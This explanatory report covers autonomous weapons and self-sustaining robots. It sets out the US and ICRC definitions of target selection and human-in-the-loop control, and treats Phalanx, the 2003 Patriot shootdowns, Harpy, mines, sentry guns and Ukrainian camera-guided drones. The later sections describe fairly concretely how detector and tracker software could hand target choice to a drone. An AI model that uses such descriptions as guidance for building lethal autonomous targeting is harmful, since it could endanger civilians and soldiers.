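# Robots that choose their own targets or find their own energy: what the evidence shows

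## What counts as a machine choosing a target or sustaining itself?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A robot has energetic autonomy if it can obtain the energy it needs without a person refuelling or recharging it. The two abilities have little technical connection. People link them mostly out of fear, because a machine with both could in principle go on fighting without human control or support.

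The word "autonomous" is unclear in both cases. People apply it to a missile that steers itself into a ship someone selected, to a landmine, and to a vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock. Whether a machine "chooses its own targets" or "finds its own energy" depends on which parts of the job it does and which a person has already done.

### The steps of an attack

A drone attack has five steps. The drone reaches the area, detects that something is there, and classifies it. The fourth step, target selection, determines which particular object or person the drone will attack. The last step, engagement, consists of the final approach and the explosion.

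A hypothetical example is a small loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target. It carries a camera and an object detector, which is software trained to find and label objects in images and give each label a confidence score. In the morning, its operator watches the video from fifteen kilometres away. The software draws boxes around three trucks on a road, and the operator taps the second one. When the drone is half a kilometre from the truck, jamming cuts the radio link, but the drone steers itself the rest of the way and hits that truck.

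In the afternoon the operator draws a rectangle on a map, two kilometres by three, sets the target type to "truck" and the time limit to twenty minutes, and launches the drone. Nobody watches the video as the drone flies to the rectangle, finds a truck that scores above a set threshold and dives on it.

| Step | Morning flight | Afternoon flight |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the area | Machine, under the operator's eye | Machine |
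| Detect | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Machine, and the operator looks too | Machine |
| Select | Operator | Machine |
| Engage | Machine | Machine |

The drone had the same hardware and nearly all the same software on both flights. In the morning it already carried out most of the steps itself, including the final dive without a pilot, which engineers call terminal guidance or last-mile guidance. It was still a guided weapon because a person had picked the truck. In the afternoon the drone picked the target itself, and that one change made it an autonomous weapon.

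That afternoon, the software compared a score with a threshold and acted on the first result that passed. The drone did not have to judge whether the truck was worth attacking, so "select" overstates what it did.

### Two definitions and no agreement

The United States officially draws the line at the same step. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find, track, identify and rank possible targets, time its shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator makes that selection.

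The classification then depends largely on what counts as a group. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a group but a model of tank is not, so the invented drone counts as autonomous in the afternoon, when it is set to "truck". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 legal analysis, describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander or the machines selected those tanks.

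Whether a missile that locks on after launch chooses its own target depends on how it is used. The Department of Defense counts such missiles as semi-autonomous when crews follow procedures meant to ensure that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into a stretch of sea that nobody had scouted, the missile would be selecting which ship to attack.

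The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses almost the same core definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The ICRC explains that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger a strike when their readings match a target profile, a generalised pattern such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

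A weapon can meet this definition without using artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines and certain guns that defend ships as autonomous weapons, whereas the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. Whether an autonomous weapon has ever killed a person therefore depends on the definition, and under the ICRC's, mines did so long ago. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has defined beforehand. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that AI models have recommended targets to officers for US forces in the war with Iran, but software that recommends targets is not a robot selecting them.

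Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but international forums still have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes sharp disagreement among delegations over a draft text in March 2026. The November talks ended with a promise of more talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The American wording may also change, because the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced in June that the Pentagon must issue an updated directive. NOTUS reported an early September deadline, but no new text appears to be public yet.

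### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists more often talk about a "loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and striking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected, as on the morning flight. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks with no one involved after launch, as in the afternoon. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Suppose the invented drone showed its chosen truck on the operator's screen and dived after ten seconds unless the operator cancelled. The operator could stop the attack only if the radio link worked and ten seconds was enough time to decide.

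The Congressional Research Service matches the three phrases to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The match is inexact because the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. They need no further input to attack, so a machine can be both autonomous and supervised by a human.

The phrase "human in the loop" is least reliable when it is used to reassure. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Yet CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis from before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The revised directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over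 the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person can meet this standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates autonomously. The directive therefore requires human judgment but not a human in the loop.

The same machine can also fall at different points on the scale, depending on how it is used. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as weapons that can run an entire mission by themselves, with an operator on the loop. Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, reports that in the field an operator must still make the final decision on each target. The drone could serve as an autonomous weapon, but it works as a semi-autonomous one because its users have decided so, and they could change that decision.

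### What the person has still decided

An operator who sets the area, the time and the target profile still makes part of the targeting decision. Some supporters of these weapons describe the machine as making a decision, but the ICRC replies that a human always decides to launch it and to carry out the attack. On the afternoon flight, the operator decided that any truck inside those six square kilometres during those twenty minutes was an acceptable target.

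How much the operator has decided depends on what else could appear in the rectangle. If a scout aircraft has just seen three army trucks there and nothing else on the road, the operator has come close to choosing a target. If the rectangle covers six hundred square kilometres and the window lasts eight hours, the operator has approved a rule and will find out later what matched it. Both flights would be autonomous under either definition.

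The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off or ask the operator for more input.

Lawyers disagree about how far such limits can satisfy a commander's legal duties. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that commanders can meet those duties without live supervision if they confine a weapon to places where they expect no civilians and take every feasible precaution to keep civilians out. The ICRC also wants tight limits but sets a harder test. It holds that the attack begins at activation, so the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as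 it is active.

That is feasible when the target's legal status doesn't change. An enemy military radar, for example, will still be a lawful target an hour later. A civilian truck becomes a lawful target only in particular circumstances, which may end before the drone arrives, and a soldier can surrender or be wounded between launch and strike. Nasu concedes that image-processing software may fail to recognise that someone is unconscious or has internal injuries. Much of the human decision therefore lies in choosing the target profile. The machine has fairly little to get wrong when the profile is "radar", and more when it is "truck". The ICRC wants governments to ban the profile "person" outright.

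### Three ways to refill, and one way to postpone

Claims about energy also need to be broken down, because "it runs without recharging" can describe very different machines. Energetic autonomy begins when a robot's energy store is replenished without a person refilling it. A large battery alone doesn't meet that standard. A robot that draws 100 watts empties a one-kilowatt-hour battery in ten hours and a two-kilowatt-hour battery in twenty, and then a person has to step in. A full fuel tank or a nuclear source that lasts for decades doesn't qualify either if the robot has no means of replacing what people loaded.

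One way to manage this is to collect ambient energy, which is energy already present in the surroundings, such as sunlight, waves or temperature differences. The difficulty is the rate at which it arrives. Suppose a small rover uses 200 watts at work and 2 watts asleep, and its solar panel averages 20 watts over day and night. In the long run the energy coming in must cover the energy going out. Write *d* for the duty cycle, the share of total time that the rover spends working and not recharging, and ignore losses in the battery:

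200*d* + 2(1 − *d*) = 20

This gives *d* = 18/198, or about 9 percent, which is a little over two hours of work a day. The rover can keep that up until a part fails. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it "runs indefinitely", but a buyer would also want to know how few hours a day it works.

Other robots, including many robot vacuum cleaners, return to a charger that people installed. They meet the definition in a narrow sense, because no one plugs them in. But they still depend on people to build the dock, keep the path to it clear and pay for the electricity, and without the dock they can run only until the battery is empty. This dependence hardly matters for a cleaner in a warehouse, but it is a serious weakness in hostile territory, where an enemy can cut the power or destroy the dock.

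Foraging requires much more of a robot, which must search its environment for a fuel, recognise it, get to it, gather it, convert it into usable energy and dispose of what remains. Every stage uses energy, and if an average trip uses more than the fuel yields, the robot runs down however much fuel is around it. A laboratory machine that runs on plant matter which a researcher puts into it demonstrates only the conversion step, so it does not count as foraging.

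### Four grades of status

Sellers have reasons to blur all these distinctions. Just Security notes that defense contractors "will often describe their products in whatever terms win procurement contracts". Four grades help distinguish a marketing claim from a machine in daily use.

| Grade | What has happened | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | The owner regularly uses the ability outside tests | Official records, or several independent accounts of routine use |
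| Combat-tested | Someone has used the ability in real fighting, perhaps only once | Material from the fighting, such as wreckage, logs or recovered software, that shows the ability at work |
| Demonstrated | The ability has worked in a trial | Published measurements, or a trial that outsiders watched, with the conditions stated |
| Claimed | Someone has said that it works | A statement by a maker, an army or a single report, with nothing independent behind it |

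The grades don't always follow in order. A navy can keep a defensive gun switched on for years and never fire it at an enemy, which makes the gun deployed but not combat-tested, while a prototype can go to the front for a week and never enter regular service. "Deployed" is also stricter here than the US Department of Defense's term "fielding", which applies as soon as a weapon is available for operational use. The combat grade doesn't apply to most energy-gathering robots.

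Each ability of a machine gets its own grade. The Altius is in use in the field, but its ability to run a whole attack alone is only claimed because, according to Just Security, the evidence for it is the company's own description. Similarly, battlefield footage of a drone diving into a truck can establish that the drone has seen combat, but not whether a person or the drone chose the truck, because the dive would look the same from outside either way.

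## Which weapons in service already choose what they hit?

Weapons that select their own targets entered service long before anyone trained a drone to recognise a truck. Production of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends American warships, began in 1978. Engineers could build such weapons early because a few numbers are enough to describe their targets, such as an object closing on a ship at missile speed or a radar transmitting in a known pattern. Comparing those numbers with sensor readings is much easier than interpreting a camera picture.

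The broadest public count is SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, spent a year collecting information on military systems from twelve arms-producing countries. By April 2017 it had listed 381 systems with some autonomous function. In 154 of them, autonomy helped with targeting:

| What the targeting software does | Systems |
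|---|---|
| Helps a person who decides whether to fire | 50 |
| Helps a person, but may also be able to fire alone | 31 |
| Can engage without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Finds targets from a platform that is unarmed (in one case, of unclear status) | 24 |

SIPRI's figure of 49 comes closest to a count of autonomous weapons. Most of these systems protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, generally under human supervision. SIPRI counted models rather than individual weapons and included systems still under development, so some of the 49 may never have reached a user. It left out missiles, torpedoes and other guided munitions, which would have needed a separate study, so in that respect the figure is too low. SIPRI drew on company websites, the trade press, interviews and YouTube videos. It looked for three independent sources on each system, often had trouble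 verifying the information, and colour-coded the entries by reliability.

There appears to be no newer count as broad. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports that companies from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe have become more prominent in a field that the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel used to lead. But the peace organisation PAX, which published the report, presents it as ten examples, so it has no total to compare with the 49.

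### Guns and missiles that defend ships and bases

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles, and assesses whether it has destroyed them. According to SIPRI, the gun's computer checks whether each object tracked by the radar is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed is between a lower and an upper limit. The gun engages only objects that meet all these conditions. If several do, close-in guns of this kind generally start with the most imminent threat.

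A ship's radar might pick up a helicopter flying away, an airliner that will pass ten kilometres overhead, and a missile five kilometres away closing at 300 metres a second. The helicopter fails the test because its range is increasing, and the airliner fails because its path doesn't end at the ship. The missile passes and will arrive in about seventeen seconds. In that time, a sailor could perhaps study one such track and approve a shot, but couldn't do so for four at once.

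The crew makes its decisions earlier. It switches the system on, can adjust the speed limits and, during operations, generally loads the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark where it is safe to fire. A supervisor can then stop an engagement. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally run this way, but says information about navies' actual rules is scarce. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, notes that the Block 1B version of Phalanx also has control stations where operators can identify a target visually before the gun engages. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile over the Red Sea, but that does not by itself establish whether anyone approved the burst.

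The three checks do not establish whose aircraft is approaching. A friendly jet in trouble could qualify as a target if it flew straight at the ship at a speed between the limits. Many larger air defence systems carry "identification, friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded signal to an aircraft and waits for the right reply, but SIPRI found that close-in guns seldom have it.

Aegis, which links the radars, computers and missiles of many American warships, covers a much larger area. Crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and SIPRI mentions no combat use of that mode. Aegis is better known for the disaster of 3 July 1988, when the crew of USS Vincennes chose the target themselves and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner. Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency,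 but the officers, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending towards them.

The fastest of these defences are the active protection systems on tanks, which detect an incoming rocket or missile and fire at it just before it hits. A system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away, which leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot. All seventeen models in SIPRI's survey detect, select and engage targets without human approval, though only seven were in use in 2017. Israel used one, Trophy, on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014, and SIPRI also found clear reports that Russia had used such systems in combat. Their combat use is some of the firmest evidence that machines have selected targets in war, although those targets were projectiles.

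Eighteen countries operate Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. Its crew can choose between two modes, which Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

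Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high degree of automation made sense there, because holding fire could have allowed a nuclear explosion, which would be worse than a mistaken shot. Patriot works much lower, where the sky also contains airliners and friendly jets. When the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode. According to Hawley, they used it in combat anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for a person to handle every step.

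### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot had to distinguish a few enemy missiles from many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. It judged eight of the nine successful and the ninth probably so. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made eleven engagements in all. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing three aircrew.

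The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, says that Patriot's computer matched the jet's flight profile to an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and launched. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

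The inquiry found several causes. The Army had programmed Patriot to look for anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement were too weak to protect a misidentified friendly aircraft, and the Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly and trust the system. The battery had never loaded the codes for one of the two relevant kinds of IFF. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure. The planners of the Tornado's route home had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' positions.

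The inquiry also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributing factor. Here "autonomous" meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Soldiers selected the Tornado because the software had mislabelled it, and they launched the missile, so Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon as the American directive defines one.

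The Hornet is harder to classify. Patriot missiles brought it down near Karbala on 2 April as Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the summary that US Central Command released twenty months later. According to that summary, operators at two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

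Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while remaining in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. That officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker, searched for the missile and found White's jet instead.

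If Hawley is right, nobody decided to attack anything at that moment, and a weapon in automatic mode killed a pilot in 2003. That would meet even the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon engaging a target. Hawley's research team had read documents from the military inquiries, but this account comes from a personal history published fourteen years after the event. The 2007 report had said simply that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version. The accounts of the launch could both be true if Central Command's "ordered" refers to the order to make the launchers ready, but the public record doesn't settle this.

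American investigators mostly blamed the way people had set up Patriot and prepared to use it, and did not conclude that the machine had escaped control. The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises. Air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and its operators were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

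The Army's board of inquiry, quoted in Hawley's 2007 report, criticised training that relied on "rote drills" and concluded that the Army should not entrust such a deadly weapon to soldiers with so little preparation. Operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crew training never included these warnings.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that crews trusted Patriot too much but doubts that a supervisor is a dependable safeguard, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then stepping in within a minute. Hawley writes that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Army later changed its training and added oversight to the firing process, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests,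 particularly when something unexpected happened.

### Harpy goes looking for radars

Phalanx and Patriot fire at incoming threats, but Harpy, a loitering munition from the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), flies out to find a target. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where destroying enemy air defences had been important. The Taiwanese thesis *以色列海軍之研究*, a study of the Israeli navy, describes Harpy as a 135-kilogram aircraft with a range of 500 kilometres.

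Before launching Harpy, its operators set a route, a search area and a library of radar signals to attack. Harpy launches from a canister on a truck or ship and flies to the search area, where its seeker listens for transmissions and compares any it detects with the library. If several match, it can prioritise the most threatening radar. It then dives almost vertically on the source. If the radar's crew switches it off during the attack, Harpy can break off, resume circling and wait for the signal to return. If it finds no target, it flies to a set place and destroys itself before its fuel runs out.

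The operators have therefore chosen an area and a kind of radar, and Harpy selects which radar to hit and when. SIPRI notes that it resembles an ordinary anti-radiation missile in this respect, but Harpy can search for much longer. IAI advertises that operators can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location", so they don't need to know that a radar is there. This is about as clear a case of machine selection as exists among weapons in service. SIPRI found that the original Harpy has no mode for a person to approve the strike, whereas the later Harop and Harpy NG can work with or without that approval.

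There is much less evidence of Harpy's use in combat. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent" and claims "unmatched mission success in combat", but it names no war, date or target. SIPRI reports that Azerbaijan used the related Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian targets, including artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers. Azerbaijan's forces reportedly kept a person in the loop, so these strikes are not evidence of a machine choosing a target. Harpy's ability to select radars is nevertheless in service, since IAI says several air forces operate the weapon and SIPRI reports exports to numerous countries.

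The United States, Britain and Germany also began work on loitering munitions that could attack without an operator, but none got past development. Cost, technical trouble and controversy over autonomous targeting all contributed. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. IAI has since offered a smaller model with more human control. Lappin, in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, reports that it combines homing on radars with a camera that an operator uses to guide the weapon.

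### Mines and sensor-fuzed munitions

A modern influence mine lies on the seabed and selects a ship by measuring the magnetic field, sound or water pressure around it, all of which change when a steel hull passes. The people who lay the mine choose its location and the ship signature that sets it off. They can also set a delay before it arms or a number of ships to let pass first. After that, it explodes when its readings match the signature. In February 1991, Iraqi influence mines badly damaged the American cruiser USS Princeton in the Persian Gulf.

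Some mines hold a torpedo in a capsule. When the mine detects the sound of a submarine, it releases the torpedo, which then chases the target. Either kind of mine can remain active for months, whereas Harpy can fly only until its fuel runs out.

Sensor-fuzed munitions choose their targets within seconds. An aircraft or gun delivers a container over a patch of ground, and the container releases small warheads that scan the surface as they fall for a signature such as the heat of a vehicle's engine. A warhead that detects one fires a slug of metal down at the source. The crew chooses the patch of ground and the moment, usually because it knows that enemy vehicles are there, but the warheads determine which vehicles to hit. American bombers used such weapons against Iraqi armour in 2003. Under the Pentagon's test of target groups, the crew has selected the targets if it drops the container on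 a tank column it can see, but not if it drops it on a road where tanks might be.

With most guided missiles, a person assigns the target and the missile only has to reach it. SIPRI found one exception in operation in 2017, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone. After checking an area for civilians and friendly forces, the crew can assign the missile that area instead of a specific target. The missile then uses radar to search for armoured vehicles, which it can reportedly distinguish from buses, cars and buildings. The crew can also guide it onto a chosen target with a laser. SIPRI cites no instance of a crew using the area search in combat.

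### Sentry guns: a person or a password

Robotic sentry guns are the most contested weapons in SIPRI's survey because they look for people, while all the weapons above look for machines or projectiles. There were only three models: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. They are remote-controlled gun turrets with day and infrared cameras that detect people by their heat and movement. The Super aEgis II can supposedly lock on to a human-sized target three kilometres away in daylight. The turrets can't tell a soldier from a civilian, although the SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

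The dispute is over whether the machine or a person decides to fire. According to SIPRI, the SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech detect intruders autonomously but then only raise an alarm. An operator takes over by remote control, speaks to the intruder through a loudspeaker and decides whether to shoot. The SGR-A1 needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

The manufacturer DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II to detect people, warn them aloud and shoot without human approval. Customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added modes with more human control. In the most restrictive mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. DODAAM says all its customers use that mode. The fully autonomous mode still exists, however, and the owner can change the setting that keeps a person in charge.

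The assurances that people authorise fire come mostly from manufacturers and journalists. SIPRI cites *Jane's Defence Weekly* for the SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech, and DODAAM's claim, as reported by the BBC, for the Super aEgis II. Neither is a published government rule. The guns' locations are also uncertain. SIPRI states that South Korea never fielded them in the Demilitarized Zone along its border with the North, because the 1953 armistice forbids it, but one of SIPRI's sources is a 2010 *Stars and Stripes* story headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ".

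Israel used Sentry Tech along the Gaza border, and DODAAM has reportedly exported the Super aEgis II to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to guard air bases and other sites. But the guns' ability to select and shoot a person without approval is only claimed, and SIPRI's survey contains no evidence that anyone has used it.

### Do defensive weapons count?

One objection is that few of these machines should count as autonomous weapons. Phalanx protects sailors from missiles and Harpy attacks equipment, so on this view neither should be classed with a robot that targets people.

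The objection has some force for Phalanx. Its target flies at the ship, the gun has a short range, and a sailor can stop the gun. Very few civilian objects approach a warship at missile speed. Whoever switches the gun on has a good idea of what it could hit. SIPRI expected most governments and civil-society experts to find most existing systems unproblematic. These are reasons to accept the weapon, but in automatic mode Phalanx still meets both the American and the ICRC definitions.

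Harpy shows why the word "defensive" is hard to rely on. It flies deep into enemy territory, searches for a radar that may not be threatening anyone at that moment, and attacks without human supervision. An air force could call this defensive because destroying air defences protects its pilots, but almost any weapon would be defensive by that reasoning.

The claim that Harpy attacks only objects is more accurate, but a warhead that destroys a radar antenna can also kill the soldiers operating the radar. SIPRI found that existing targeting software cannot detect whether civilians are near a target. Patriot's target profile in 2003 was also an object, and the people it killed were inside aircraft. The distinction between objects and people is more useful for deciding what to prohibit, which is how the ICRC uses it in its proposal to ban the target profile "person".

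A stronger argument for excluding Harpy relies on a stricter definition of "autonomous". In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence published a definition, quoted by SIPRI, that reserves the term for systems "capable of understanding a higher-level of intent and direction". Harpy only matches signals against a list, and SIPRI agrees that such software is closer to basic automation than to autonomy. The British definition describes a real difference in sophistication, but it would also exclude every weapon described here, including one that can pass over one radar and dive on another when no person has picked either.

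## How does a drone with a camera pick a target, and how reliably?

Harpy only has to match a radar signal against a library. A short list of measurements can't describe a truck, because a truck looks different from the front and from above, in snow and under a net. A drone that looks for trucks therefore needs software trained on many labelled pictures to recognize them.

### From the picture to the dive

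CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, describes how Ukrainian drones with cameras pick targets. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

The camera supplies 30 or more frames a second, each with up to millions of pixels. In each frame, a neural network called the object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.89; truck, 0.34; tank, 0.12". A confidence threshold of 0.8 would leave only the first truck.

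A second program, the tracker, links the boxes from frame to frame, so that the truck in one picture counts as the same truck in the next. Steering software then converts the position of the box into flight commands. If the truck drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left.

Only the detector can recognise a truck. The tracker follows a patch of the image and can drift onto something else. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition, locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

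A high confidence score does not guarantee a correct identification. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems in which the screen showed a military vehicle's designation and an identification probability of 89 percent. Such a number reflects how well the picture fits what the network learned for that label. If a vehicle was missing from the training pictures, the network may still give it the nearest available label, sometimes with a high score.

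Much of the work therefore goes into collecting and labelling footage. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, built a large labelled collection of drone footage, plus a separate set for checking finished models, which includes tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. The team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. Small models also fit on the cheap chips that a disposable drone can carry. Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025), points out that a drone out of radio contact would have to base a strike decision solely on the data stored on board, while conditions on the battlefield change quickly.

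### Finding the way without satellites

A drone has to reach the right area before it can look for a target, and jammers often block satellite navigation. Long-range Ukrainian drones get around this by navigating with a camera. Before launch, planners load satellite and terrain images, along with a route that usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defences. In flight, the computer finds where the camera view best matches the stored images and takes that as the drone's position.

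A related method, visual odometry, needs no stored map. The software measures how far the ground has shifted between one frame and the next and adds up the shifts, so small errors accumulate. If the error came to 2 percent of the distance flown, a drone would be 40 metres off after two kilometres and one kilometre off after fifty, unless it corrected its position by matching a frame to a stored image. The method also needs visible detail on the ground. The version made by Skydio, an American drone maker, at first worked only at altitudes below 30 metres, and the company later extended the limit to 300.

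Both methods locate the drone but don't choose its target. People choose the target long before takeoff for the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries. The Lyutyi flies parts of its route by itself, but one operator told CSIS that each mission normally comes with a 15-to-20-page plan describing the target and the flight minute by minute, and the final approach is mainly manual.

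### What the jump to 70 or 80 percent measures

Most small strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video. The hardest part is the end of the flight. The signal can lag by two to three seconds, and a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres in that time. Hills and buildings block the radio as the drone descends. Portable jammers around valuable vehicles can cut the link within 200 to 300 metres.

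Terminal guidance steers the drone during the last part of its attack, after the pilot has chosen a target. Manufacturers described the VGI-9 as one of the most widely used systems. Its pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock, and the drone then flies itself into the selected point. If the link holds, the pilot can still adjust the aim, for example towards thinner armour. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, sells a camera and small computer for about $50 to $100 that work in a similar way. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, and the software tracks it and flies the drone.

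CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The figure comes from interviews in which people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that it was right. Some of those companies sell the equipment, and the report does not include the number of flights behind the figure.

CSIS also states that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, which is roughly consistent with the success rates. An attacker would need about eight drones per hit on average at a 12 percent success rate, and between one and two at 75 percent. The report's summary that strikes became "three to four times more likely to succeed" fits less well, since going from 20 to 80 percent is a fourfold gain but going from 10 to 70 is sevenfold. The gain would be nearer twofold for highly skilled pilots, who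 already succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time without help.

The jump to 70 or 80 percent is evidence that software is good at reaching targets that people point out, but it doesn't show how well software chooses targets. CSIS defines last-mile navigation as the steering that starts once the operator has confirmed the target, and a success means landing within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius". If a pilot marked a farmer's truck by mistake and the drone hit it, that would still count as a success.

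### Letting the detector choose

When a pilot flips The Fourth Law's switch, the only information the tracker receives is which patch of the picture to follow. If the drone also carries an object detector, a programmer could use the detector's highest-scoring box to supply that information instead. The tracking, steering and dive would stay the same, as they did between the morning and afternoon flights of the hypothetical loitering munition.

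Some Ukrainian products were close to choosing their own targets in 2025. The company ZIR sells a module about the size of a bar of soap. According to CSIS, it automatically detects targets and locks onto them from a kilometre away. ZIR was working towards missions in which a drone would search a specified zone and attack what it found there without any communication. Another company, The Fourth Law, was testing automatic targeting, one stage of a five-stage plan that ends with drones taking off and landing by themselves.

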